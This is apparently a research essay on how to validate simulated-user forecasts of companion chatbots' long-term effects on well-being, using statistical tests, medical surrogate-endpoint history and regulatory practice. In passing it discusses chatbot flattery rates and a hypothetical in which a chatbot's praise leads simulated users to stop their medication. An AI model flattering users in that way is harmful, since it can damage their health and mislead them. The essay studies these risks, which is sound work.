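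The simulated cohort is worth running twice. In the first run, which is the forecast, the simulated users decide when to chat and when to stop, and the program uses nothing recorded after the first wave. In the second run, each simulated user has the same number of sessions on the same dates as the real person, as in the exercise study. This run can't count as a forecast because it uses later logs, which contain clues about the outcome, such as a long silence after someone has made friends. But if only the second run succeeds, the simulator is probably wrong about how much people chat, not about what chatting does to them.

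### When the chatbot changes during follow-up

Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's records of new models, moderation rules or design changes, and could not tell whether any of these changes had affected their results. Their first survey alone took a year to collect, from September 2024 to September 2025, so people may have been using different versions of Character.AI when they joined the study.

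The treatment can vary even within a single named model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions, which can change without a new name or version number.

An update also changes what people say to the chatbot. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which an old and a new model draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails, but for difficult ones the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model also writes excellent routine drafts much more often, and users who receive one bring a difficult email next. In the second round, the new model therefore has a lower overall success rate than the old one (72% versus 83%), even though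 it is better, because it gets mostly difficult requests while the old one gets mostly routine ones.

In the same way, an update that made a companion chatbot better at discussing grief could make the conversations in its logs sadder by leading people to raise the subject more often. A test would miss this if it replayed old messages or used simulated users who raise the same subjects whatever the chatbot does. An improvement may also have no visible effect at first, because people who learned that the chatbot was useless on some subject may not raise it again for months.

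Li derives a limit on how much this can matter. Let $d$ be the difference between two versions on the same messages, $v$ the total variation distance between the subjects that users bring to each version, and $r$ the gap between the new version's highest and lowest average score on any subject. The overall difference in live use must have the same sign as $d$ if

$$|d| \geq v \times r$$

Suppose the new version's flattery rate is 10 percentage points lower on the same messages, and ranges from 20% on practical subjects to 70% on emotional ones, so $r$ is 50 points. If the update moves 10% of conversations to a different subject, that shift can change the average rate by at most 5 points, and the new version still flatters less overall. If it moves 30%, the shift could change the average by as much as 15 points, so the new version could flatter more or less overall. Nobody knows $v$, the share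 of conversations that move, before the update, but Li suggests estimating it from earlier releases.

The best remedy is a log of which version each person used in each session, so that the program can use the same one. The company could also keep a random group on the old version, though it may have good reasons not to if the update fixes a safety problem. An outside researcher with no log can run the whole simulation once with the old version and once with the new. If the two predictions are close, the missing log matters little, but if they are far apart, the cohort can't test either of them properly.

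### Registering a prediction and scoring it

The researcher then posts her predictions in a dated public record before anyone on the team sees the human results. Each prediction needs a range as well as a single number. For the Character.AI cohort, she might predict that people with chatbot use one standard deviation higher at the first survey will have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, after the same adjustments that Zhang and colleagues made. She might also predict that the estimate will fall between −0.12 and 0.06.

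The researcher can obtain the range by simulating the whole cohort 100 times, fitting the equation to each simulated cohort and keeping the middle 95 estimates. This works only if simulated people vary as much as real ones, and they usually vary less. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) found that emotions in simulated legal testimony rose and fell more smoothly, and within a narrower range, than in real testimony. Too little variation would make the range of estimates too narrow, so the researcher should check its width on an older wave and widen it if necessary before registering.

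She should also name one main outcome. With ten independent outcomes and a correct 95% range for each, all ten would fall inside their ranges only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), even with a perfect simulator. A poor simulator tested on ten outcomes will probably predict at least one correctly, and a press release could then highlight that result.

Scoring should compare the simulation with cheap alternatives that had the same information, including the persistence baseline, a regression and the prediction that the chatbot has no effect. For individual scores, a common summary is

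$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the simulation}}{\text{mean squared error of the baseline}}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the baseline. In the loneliness example from the panel surveys, the regression had a typical error of 6.0 points. A simulation with a typical error of 5.7 would have a skill of 0.10. One with a typical error of 6.5 would have a skill of −0.17, and the regression would be cheaper and more accurate.

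Group results need a separate score from individual predictions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports on digital twins that reproduced average human effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average. For confirmatory research, the paper proposes judging twins by whether they reduce uncertainty about people, which is a stricter test than whether the averages match.

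### What 439 people can and can't rule out

When two standardised quantities have an association near zero, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{438}} \approx 0.048$$

for the 439 people who returned to the Character.AI survey. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, or about ±0.09. The real analysis adjusts for several other variables, which could make the interval wider or narrower, but the published one, from −0.13 to 0.06 around an estimate of −0.03, is almost exactly this wide.

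Suppose three simulations had predicted values of −0.03, zero and −0.30 for this association. The interval contains the first two, so the cohort data can't distinguish between them, even though the first matches the estimate to two decimal places. The third is more than five standard errors from the estimate, so it is clearly inconsistent with the data.

If the true association were −0.03, researchers with 439 people at follow-up would have only about a 10% chance of finding it statistically significant. For an 80% chance, they would need about 8,700 people at follow-up. If only 37% returned, as in this cohort, they would have to recruit about 23,500. With 439 people, the smallest association they would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.13.

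Following the same people through more sessions doesn't always make the comparison between two chatbots more precise. Li analyses a simple model in which each message depends on the other party's previous message. Averaging over more turns makes the comparison more precise when this mutual influence is weak, but less precise when it is strong, because early chance differences then grow as the conversation continues. *PRISM-X* found weak influence between real users and chatbots, but it measured this only within single conversations.

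### When agreement is a real finding

Researchers often report "no significant difference" between simulated and human results and treat this as a match. But small studies can miss large differences, so any simulator could pass this test if the study had few enough participants. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 155 people finished. If the two groups were about equal in size and their average loneliness had been identical, the 95% interval for the effect would still have run from about −0.31 to 0.31 standard deviations. That result would fit a simulation that predicted no effect on loneliness, but also one that predicted an effect of 0.2 in either direction. The same caution applies to the models that did well in the study of changing opinions.

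An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest error that would not matter for the decision at hand. If $D$ is the human estimate minus the prediction and $SE$ is its standard error, the two agree only when

$$-\delta < D - 1.645\,SE \qquad\text{and}\qquad D + 1.645\,SE < \delta$$

To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval for the error must lie inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. A small study fails because its interval is wide, so more data make agreement easier to establish with this test.

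The table shows how many people this requires for the association in the Character.AI cohort. The numbers are for a prediction with no random variation, so testing a simulation that has some would require slightly more people.

| Margin | Chance that a perfect prediction passes with 439 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0% | 9,500 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 3,400 |
| 0.10 | 35% | 860 |
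| 0.15 | 86% | 380 |

With 439 people, the margin has to be about 0.15 for a perfect simulator to have a good chance of passing. That margin is so loose that, given the published estimate of −0.03, every prediction between −0.10 and 0.04 would pass, including a prediction of no association. A pass would show that the simulation was right to within 0.15. This could reassure someone worried about an association of −0.30, but it would not show that the simulator had detected a small harm. Showing that requires a margin smaller than the predicted effect.

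The researcher must set the margin before she sees the results, because afterwards she could always choose one wide enough for the simulation to pass. The margin should depend on how she plans to use the predictions. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot needs a warning might accept a larger error than a company choosing between two similar versions of a chatbot.

If the interval for the error lies wholly inside the margin, the prediction and the cohort agree. If it lies wholly outside, they disagree. If it crosses the margin, the test is inconclusive because the cohort was too small. For the prediction of −0.30, the error is 0.27 with a 90% interval from 0.19 to 0.35, which is outside every margin in the table, so the prediction and the cohort disagree.

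### Finding out why the results agree or disagree

Factors other than the simulator's quality can produce either a match or a mismatch with the human data. Each explanation in the table has a check whose result depends on whether that explanation is correct.

| Result | Possible explanation | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The simulator is sound | Forecast a new wave or a second cohort in which the simple baselines predict something different. A sound simulator should succeed again. |
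| Agreement | Leakage | Score unpublished outcomes, using a model trained before the study appeared. Accuracy falls if the model knew the results. |
| Agreement | Stable scores | Compare predicted and real changes for each person. The match disappears if the simulation only repeated early scores. |
| Agreement | A shared trend | Simulate the same people without the chatbot. If the same change appears, the match says nothing about the chatbot. |
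| Agreement | A weak test | Score a deliberately wrong prediction, such as one ten times too large. If it passes too, the test could not have failed anyone. |
| Disagreement | The simulator | Compare real and simulated messages in a single session, with the same chatbot and subject. A large gap here can't come from anything that happened later. |
| Disagreement | Attrition | Calculate the bounds that the missing people allow. If the prediction lies within them, the cohort hasn't refuted it. |
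| Disagreement | The questionnaire | Use only questions with the same wording in every wave, and compare a second measure of the same outcome. The gap shrinks if the wording caused it. |
| Disagreement | Mismatched use | Rerun the simulation with each person's recorded sessions. The gap shrinks if the amount or timing of use was wrong. |
| Disagreement | A changed product | Compare people whose follow-up included an update with those whose follow-up did not, and rerun with each version. The gap appears only where the versions differ. |

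The check for stable scores is easiest in a cohort with many waves. *Reading Between The Lines* compared the emotional course of simulated and real testimony and found an average correlation of 0.148. The researchers then shuffled the order of events 1,000 times, and every shuffled version had a lower correlation. A simulation that had captured only a witness's usual mood would have done just as well after shuffling, so this one had followed some of the real ups and downs, though a correlation of 0.148 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. A cohort with only two waves has no order to shuffle, but the researcher can instead pair each person's real change with someone else's predicted change. If the predictions fit equally well after this swap, they contain no information about who changed.

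Comparing simulated and real users over a single session is the easiest check on the simulator. Many simulators would probably fail it, as did the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested, which were too cooperative. If a simulated user is already too easy to please in the first session, there is little point in attributing a wrong prediction at month twelve to the questionnaire.

Several explanations can be true at once, and the errors they describe can cancel out. When Williams and colleagues separated the errors in their forecasts, those from the testing environment and those from outdated conversations sometimes went in opposite directions. A simulated cohort could likewise overstate the harm of each session, understate the number of sessions, and still predict the right total. The researcher should therefore run the checks even when the prediction matches the human data, although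 a failed prediction gives her more reason to do so.

The prediction of −0.30 shows how a researcher might narrow down the cause of a disagreement. She would first check the units, since too little variation among simulated users can inflate a standardised result. If the gap remains after she converts both results to points, she can turn to attrition. If she treats the overall association as a weighted average of the associations among people who returned and people who didn't, the association among the missing 743 would have had to be about −0.46 for −0.30 to be correct for the whole cohort. That is about fifteen times as strong as among those who returned. It isn't impossible, since the missing people had used chatbots more intensively, but someone defending the prediction would need evidence for it.

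The questionnaire is an unlikely cause in this case, because the same six well-being questions appeared in both surveys. It would be a more likely cause if the prediction had been about companionship. People chose one main reason for using the chatbots in the first survey but rated each reason separately in the second, so some of the apparent change in companionship use could come from the new format.

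The remaining possible explanations are the amount of use, the product and the simulator. A rerun with matched use could test the amount of use only roughly, because the cohort recorded people's estimates of their daily time, not their sessions. Nobody outside the company can test the effect of the product without the company's record of updates. Even a researcher who found the simulator convincing in single sessions would have to report that the prediction had failed and that the available data could not show why.

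## Why agreement on some measures does not validate the others

Suppose that in a back-test of a companion chatbot, the simulated users chat for about as many minutes a day as the people in the cohort and reveal about as much about themselves. The simulation also forecasts that a year of use will make people lonelier, but nobody has the human loneliness scores yet. The matches on engagement and self-disclosure are not enough to conclude that the loneliness forecast is probably right too.

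The argument also has to assume that the simulator's errors on these measures share a cause. Anything that distorted the loneliness forecast would then probably have distorted the forecasts of engagement and self-disclosure too, so accuracy on those two would be evidence for the loneliness forecast. But if the errors have separate causes, the simulator could predict engagement and self-disclosure exactly and still be far off on loneliness.

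### When errors share a cause

Some faults would plausibly affect many outcomes. Simulated users who are too easy to please might chat for too long, confide too much and report too much benefit, so realistic engagement and self-disclosure would be some evidence that the simulator doesn't have this fault. Other faults affect only some outcomes. The simulated nurse's self-disclosure depends on the messages that a language model writes during her sessions. Her loneliness at month twelve also depends on whether she makes friends, which the program generates between sessions. The program could generate far too many friendships even if her messages were realistic.

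A small error on engagement would suggest a small error on loneliness if, across many back-tests, simulators with larger errors on one also had larger errors on the other. Researchers could also repair a suspected fault and check whether the errors on all the measures shrink together. They did not in Li and Ji's climate simulations, where telling the model to treat attitudes and behaviour independently increased its errors for action but generally reduced them for belief and policy support.

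The models' errors in predicting individual scores also differed by outcome, averaging 15 to 18 points out of 100 for belief and policy support but 41 to 43 for action. The regressions did about as badly on action, so much of the gap arises because action is hard for any method to predict. Still, someone who had checked only belief and policy support would have expected far smaller errors for action.

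Even a shared cause may not help much. Suppose that simulators' errors in loneliness effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and correlate at $\rho$ with their errors for engagement. If both follow bell curves, learning that a simulator got engagement exactly right reduces the standard deviation of its likely loneliness error to

$$0.30 \times \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

This is 0.26 with a correlation of 0.5, which is hardly an improvement. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.13, which is still larger than the effects on emotional and social health in the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots.

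### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem. A trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of the outcome they care about. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a measure counts as a surrogate only if testing whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome.

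He turned this into two conditions. Let $\lambda_T$ be the rate at which the true outcome $T$ occurs at time $t$ among people who have not yet had it. Let $x$ be the treatment and $S(t)$ the history of the surrogate up to that time. Then

$$\lambda_T\{t;\,S(t),\,x\} = \lambda_T\{t;\,S(t)\}$$

$$\lambda_T\{t;\,S(t)\} \neq \lambda_T(t)$$

The first condition requires that a person's treatment not help predict their risk once we know their history on the surrogate. The second requires that the surrogate provide some information about the outcome. Prentice also had to exclude cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate but the effects of those changes on average risk exactly cancel out.

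The first condition is demanding. Suppose a researcher wants to use daily minutes of chatting as a surrogate for becoming severely lonely. Two people with the same history of minutes would need to have the same risk of severe loneliness, whether their chatbot was warm or cold. If that risk depends on what the chatbot says as well as on the time spent, the condition fails.

Prentice describes an example from breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that all other breast cancers carried almost no risk of death. It would also have to be narrow enough that women with advanced cancer had the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that Prentice's conditions are hard to verify,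 and that they match his definition only for outcomes with two possible values. A loneliness score has more than two, so the match does not hold for it.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that irregular beats were associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. Three drugs suppressed the beats well, and American regulators approved them for patients with severe forms of the condition. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although no trial had shown that the drugs helped people live longer.

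The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, then tested this in people who had survived a heart attack. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats had responded to one of the drugs, so the surrogate had already improved for everyone in the comparison. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo. Later results showed that the third drug, moricizine, also increased the risk of death.

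Fewer irregular beats should have meant fewer deaths, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way. The trial's drug and placebo groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks, but researchers would have been wrong to conclude from this that the drugs were safe.

### How a simulator differs from a surrogate

A surrogate stands in for an outcome in the same people. When a researcher cites a simulator's accurate predictions of engagement to support its loneliness forecast, she is instead using engagement as a stand-in for the simulator's general reliability. This inference requires the simulator's error on engagement to be informative about its error on loneliness, but it doesn't require engagement to cause loneliness or correlate with it.

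Prentice's conditions can be adapted to this case, although he did not write about simulators. Let $e_V$ be the errors on the validated measures, $e_U$ the error on an unvalidated one, and $c$ the context, meaning the population, time span and AI system. The adapted conditions are

$$P(e_U \mid e_V,\,c) = P(e_U \mid e_V)$$

$$P(e_U \mid e_V) \neq P(e_U)$$

The first requires the errors to be linked in the same way in every context, so that a researcher could learn the link from adults using one chatbot for a month and apply it to teenagers using another for a year. The second is a form of the shared-cause premise. Nobody has enough back-tests of long-term chatbot use to check either.

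Medical researchers are in a much better position to judge surrogates, because they can compare them with true outcomes across dozens of completed trials and often understand some of the biology that connects the two. A simulated relationship between outcomes cannot replace such data. With one prompt, Li and Ji's simulation predicted effects on belief and action that correlated at 0.82 across interventions, but in the human data the correlation was −0.03. An analyst who saw only the simulation would have concluded that belief was an excellent surrogate for action. Eleven interventions are few for estimating a correlation, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

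CAST is still a fair warning for simulations. Arrhythmias did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but researchers were wrong to assume that nothing else about the drugs affected survival. A researcher makes the same kind of mistake if she finds that a simulator handles conversations well and assumes that nothing else in the program could distort the loneliness forecast.

### Several outcomes, each measured in several ways

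Matching three measures may not count as three independent successes. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every psychological score reflects both the trait the researcher wants to measure and the method of measuring it. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they cite, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The ratings seem to have reflected classmates' general opinion of a child more than either trait.

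Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring several traits by several methods. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity). They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those measures use the same method (discriminant validity).

In a back-test, a language model might score both engagement and self-disclosure from the same transcripts. If the model gives high scores to long, emotional messages, a simulator that writes such messages at the right rate could match people on both measures. That match would be little evidence that the simulator can predict loneliness on a questionnaire. A better test would measure loneliness and dependence with both transcript scoring and questionnaires in the human and simulated cohorts, then compare the correlations. The numbers below are invented.

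| Pair of measures | Human cohort | Simulated cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness by questionnaire and from transcripts | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Loneliness and dependence, both by questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Loneliness and dependence, both from transcripts | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Loneliness by questionnaire, dependence from transcripts | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Among the human participants, the two measures of loneliness agree more with each other than either does with a measure of dependence. Among the simulated users, loneliness and dependence measured by the same method correlate more strongly than the two measures of loneliness do. The simulator seems to produce users who are doing well or badly in general. A comparison of averages could miss this, because the simulated averages could all be correct.

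Researchers should compare the simulated correlations with the human ones, not with an ideal. Campbell and Fiske found that the method strongly influenced scores in most of the human data they examined, so a faithful simulation should show some of the same influence. A plain table of correlations is a sensible start. More elaborate statistical models try to separate traits from methods, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to extend the framework, reports that they often fail to reach a solution and that researchers disagree about which model to use.

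### Judging a model for a stated use

In regulating medical products, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a computer model for its "context of use", the model's specific role in answering a specific question, rather than as simply valid or invalid. RAPS (2022), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the agency adopted this approach for medical devices because companies often failed to explain why their models were credible for the purpose at hand. The FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers models built from physics or known mechanisms, so it does not apply to language models that simulate users.

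A later draft, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), applies the same idea to AI models used to develop and manufacture drugs. A company first states the question, the context of use and the risk. It then plans the tests, runs them, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

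The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the agency's examples, an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the model has a lot of influence and an error could be very serious. In another, an AI system checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. An error could again be serious, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is medium.

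The same simulation of a companion chatbot can therefore need much more evidence for one use than for another. It has limited influence if a company uses it only to choose designs for a human trial, but the greatest possible influence if the company releases a design because the simulated users stayed well.

Accepting a method for one use does not validate it for another. The FDA keeps a database of cases in which it has considered alternatives to animal testing, including computer models. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the agency warns there that a method's appearance in an earlier review is not general approval. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) explains that European and American regulators have agreed on principles for AI in drug development, including a clear context of use. None of these documents governs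 simulated chatbot users, but the same reasoning applies to them.

### What three successes rule out

Suppose a researcher draws three outcomes at random from a long list, and the simulator predicts all three correctly. Let $f$ be the share of outcomes on the list that it would get wrong. The chance of three successes is $(1-f)^3$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at the 95% level makes that chance 5%:

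$$(1-f)^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - \sqrt[3]{0.05} \approx 0.63$$

The simulator could therefore be wrong about as many as 63% of the untested outcomes. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure on a fourth random outcome would be one in five. But a company would need many more successes to rule out a high failure rate.

| Outcomes drawn at random, all predicted correctly | Failure rate still compatible at the 95% level |
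|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if a cohort study measured only twelve outcomes and the simulator matched the data on three chosen at random, it could still fail on six of the other nine.

These figures assume that a wrong prediction never passes. If each test passes a wrong prediction 20% of the time, the 63% becomes 79%. At 37%, three successes can't rule out a simulator whose predictions are all wrong. Small cohorts and wide margins make false passes more likely.

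The calculation also assumes that outcomes are selected at random, but researchers usually choose ones that are easy to measure. Suppose four of the twelve outcomes concern the conversations and eight concern life outside them, and the simulator is right about only the first four. Three outcomes drawn at random would all pass less than 2% of the time, while three chosen from the conversations would always pass. The second case is more realistic because conversations are the easiest thing to compare between real and simulated users, and in that case even the 63% limit is too optimistic.

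### Rules for limiting what a back-test supports

A successful back-test should support a specific claim that states the outcome, population, time span and AI system. For example, the claim might be that a simulator predicts the difference in average loneliness between two named versions of a chatbot to within 0.15 standard deviations, among American adults, over twelve weeks. The claim should also say whether the prediction is about averages or individuals, since GPT-4o was far better at predicting averages in *PRISM-X*. If the claim is about an effect, accurate answers are not enough, because Li and Ji found that accuracy in predicting answers was a poor guide to accuracy in predicting effects.

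Cholesterol research shows why a claim about a simulator's accuracy should specify the AI system. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which diets, hormones and various drugs lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Lower cholesterol was accompanied by lower mortality with simvastatin, but not with the earlier treatments as a group. Similarly, a simulator that predicts the effects of a chatbot giving practical advice may fail for one that acts as a romantic partner.

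A change to the prompts may improve predictions of individual answers more in some populations than in others without doing the same for predicted effects. Li and Ji's revised prompts improved predictions of individual answers most in richer countries and those with wider internet access, but none of the country characteristics they examined was associated with a greater improvement in predicted effects.

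There are too many of these narrow claims to test each one. Five outcomes, four populations, three time spans and four chatbots make 240 combinations, and nobody will run 240 cohort studies, so researchers will have to extend some results to untested combinations. They should label those forecasts as extrapolations and next test the combinations where an error would do the most harm.

Some outcomes should stay hidden until the end, as with the answers in a sealed wave. If someone outside the project draws them at random from everything the cohort measured, the 63% calculation applies. But the researcher can't use the hidden results to improve the simulator, and once she has seen them, she can't use them as a fresh test.

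The draw should cover different kinds of harm. Mitchell and colleagues divide the long-term risks of chatbots into socio-affective (such as loneliness), cognitive (such as losing skills), epistemic (such as changed beliefs), and clinical (such as addiction). If ten hidden measures all covered mood and friendship, the other three categories would go untested.

The shared-cause premise also needs testing. For each outcome, the researcher predicts the simulator's error from its errors on the other outcomes, then compares that prediction with the actual error. Suppose the errors are 0.05 standard deviations for engagement, 0.10 for self-disclosure and 0.06 for satisfaction. The simplest prediction for loneliness is their average, 0.07. If the actual error is 0.08, the premise has passed one test, but if it is 0.40, the small errors on the other three outcomes were misleading.

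Establishing the premise would take many more tests. If the errors on two outcomes really correlated at 0.5, researchers would need about 29 independent back-tests for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. These tests could not all use the same cohort. If its members had an unusually bad year, every simulator would appear too optimistic on several outcomes at once, and the shared error would seem to come from the simulators when it actually came from the sample.

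Researchers should report every outcome they tested, including the failures. A simulator with only a 30% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass at least three about 62% of the time, and researchers could publish just those successes. Full reporting also makes good simulators look worse, so readers need to know how many failures to expect by chance.

Finally, the licence should lapse when the simulator or the chatbot changes. The FDA's draft warns that an AI model's performance can change when new inputs differ from its training data, and calls for continued checks. This rule is hard to apply to chatbots, because the chatbot could change and the licence expire before a year-long cohort has finished.

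When only the simulator changes, rerunning it on the old human data is quick, though the new model's training data may include the published results. If the chatbot changes, the old human data can't show how people respond to the new version. A short trial could check whether its early effects resemble those of the old version. If they do, the company has some reason to keep using the old forecast provisionally, but the effects could still differ after a year.

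### Harms too rare or too slow to validate

One objection is that these rules allow simulation only where it is least needed. If a cohort has to confirm a forecast of loneliness at twelve months, the researcher could have used the cohort alone. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000 or takes ten years to appear, the human data needed to check a forecast may never exist.

Rare harms are hard to rule out in people. If researchers follow $n$ people and see no cases, the highest rate compatible with that result is about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 people, all followed for long enough. Simulating 30,000 users costs far less, but if none of them develops a delusion, the result limits only how often the simulator produces delusions, not how often people develop them.

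The rules restrict the use of unvalidated numbers, not simulation as a whole. A company needs validated numbers to tell a regulator that fewer than one user in 10,000 will come to harm, or to release a product without a human trial, but it doesn't need them to find out what might go wrong. Similarly, in medicine, Fleming and DeMets accept surrogates in early trials that test whether a drug is promising enough to study further, but rarely in the final trials that test whether patients benefit.

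Suppose some simulated users stop taking their medication after a chatbot praises their independence. Researchers can act on this possibility immediately, even though the simulation doesn't establish whether real patients would do the same, or how many. They can test whether the chatbot gives the same praise when real patients' messages mention medication, add a question about missed doses to the next cohort survey, and look for similar cases in incident reports. If the idea is wrong, they have lost some time and perhaps made the chatbot more cautious than necessary.

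As with ranking designs, this use of simulation supports inferences in only one direction. A simulated harm is a reason to look for a real one, but researchers shouldn't stop looking just because a simulation shows no harm.

Slow harms make the choice harder, because people may have to decide about a chatbot years before anyone can measure its effects. A simulated ten-year forecast can still help them compare possibilities, such as how much worse the outcome would be if dependence grew every year instead of levelling off after the first. They should present the forecast as what follows from stated assumptions, without saying how likely it is. Meanwhile, the company can release the chatbot to fewer people at first, keep a randomly chosen group without access for as long as that is ethical, and measure both groups every year.
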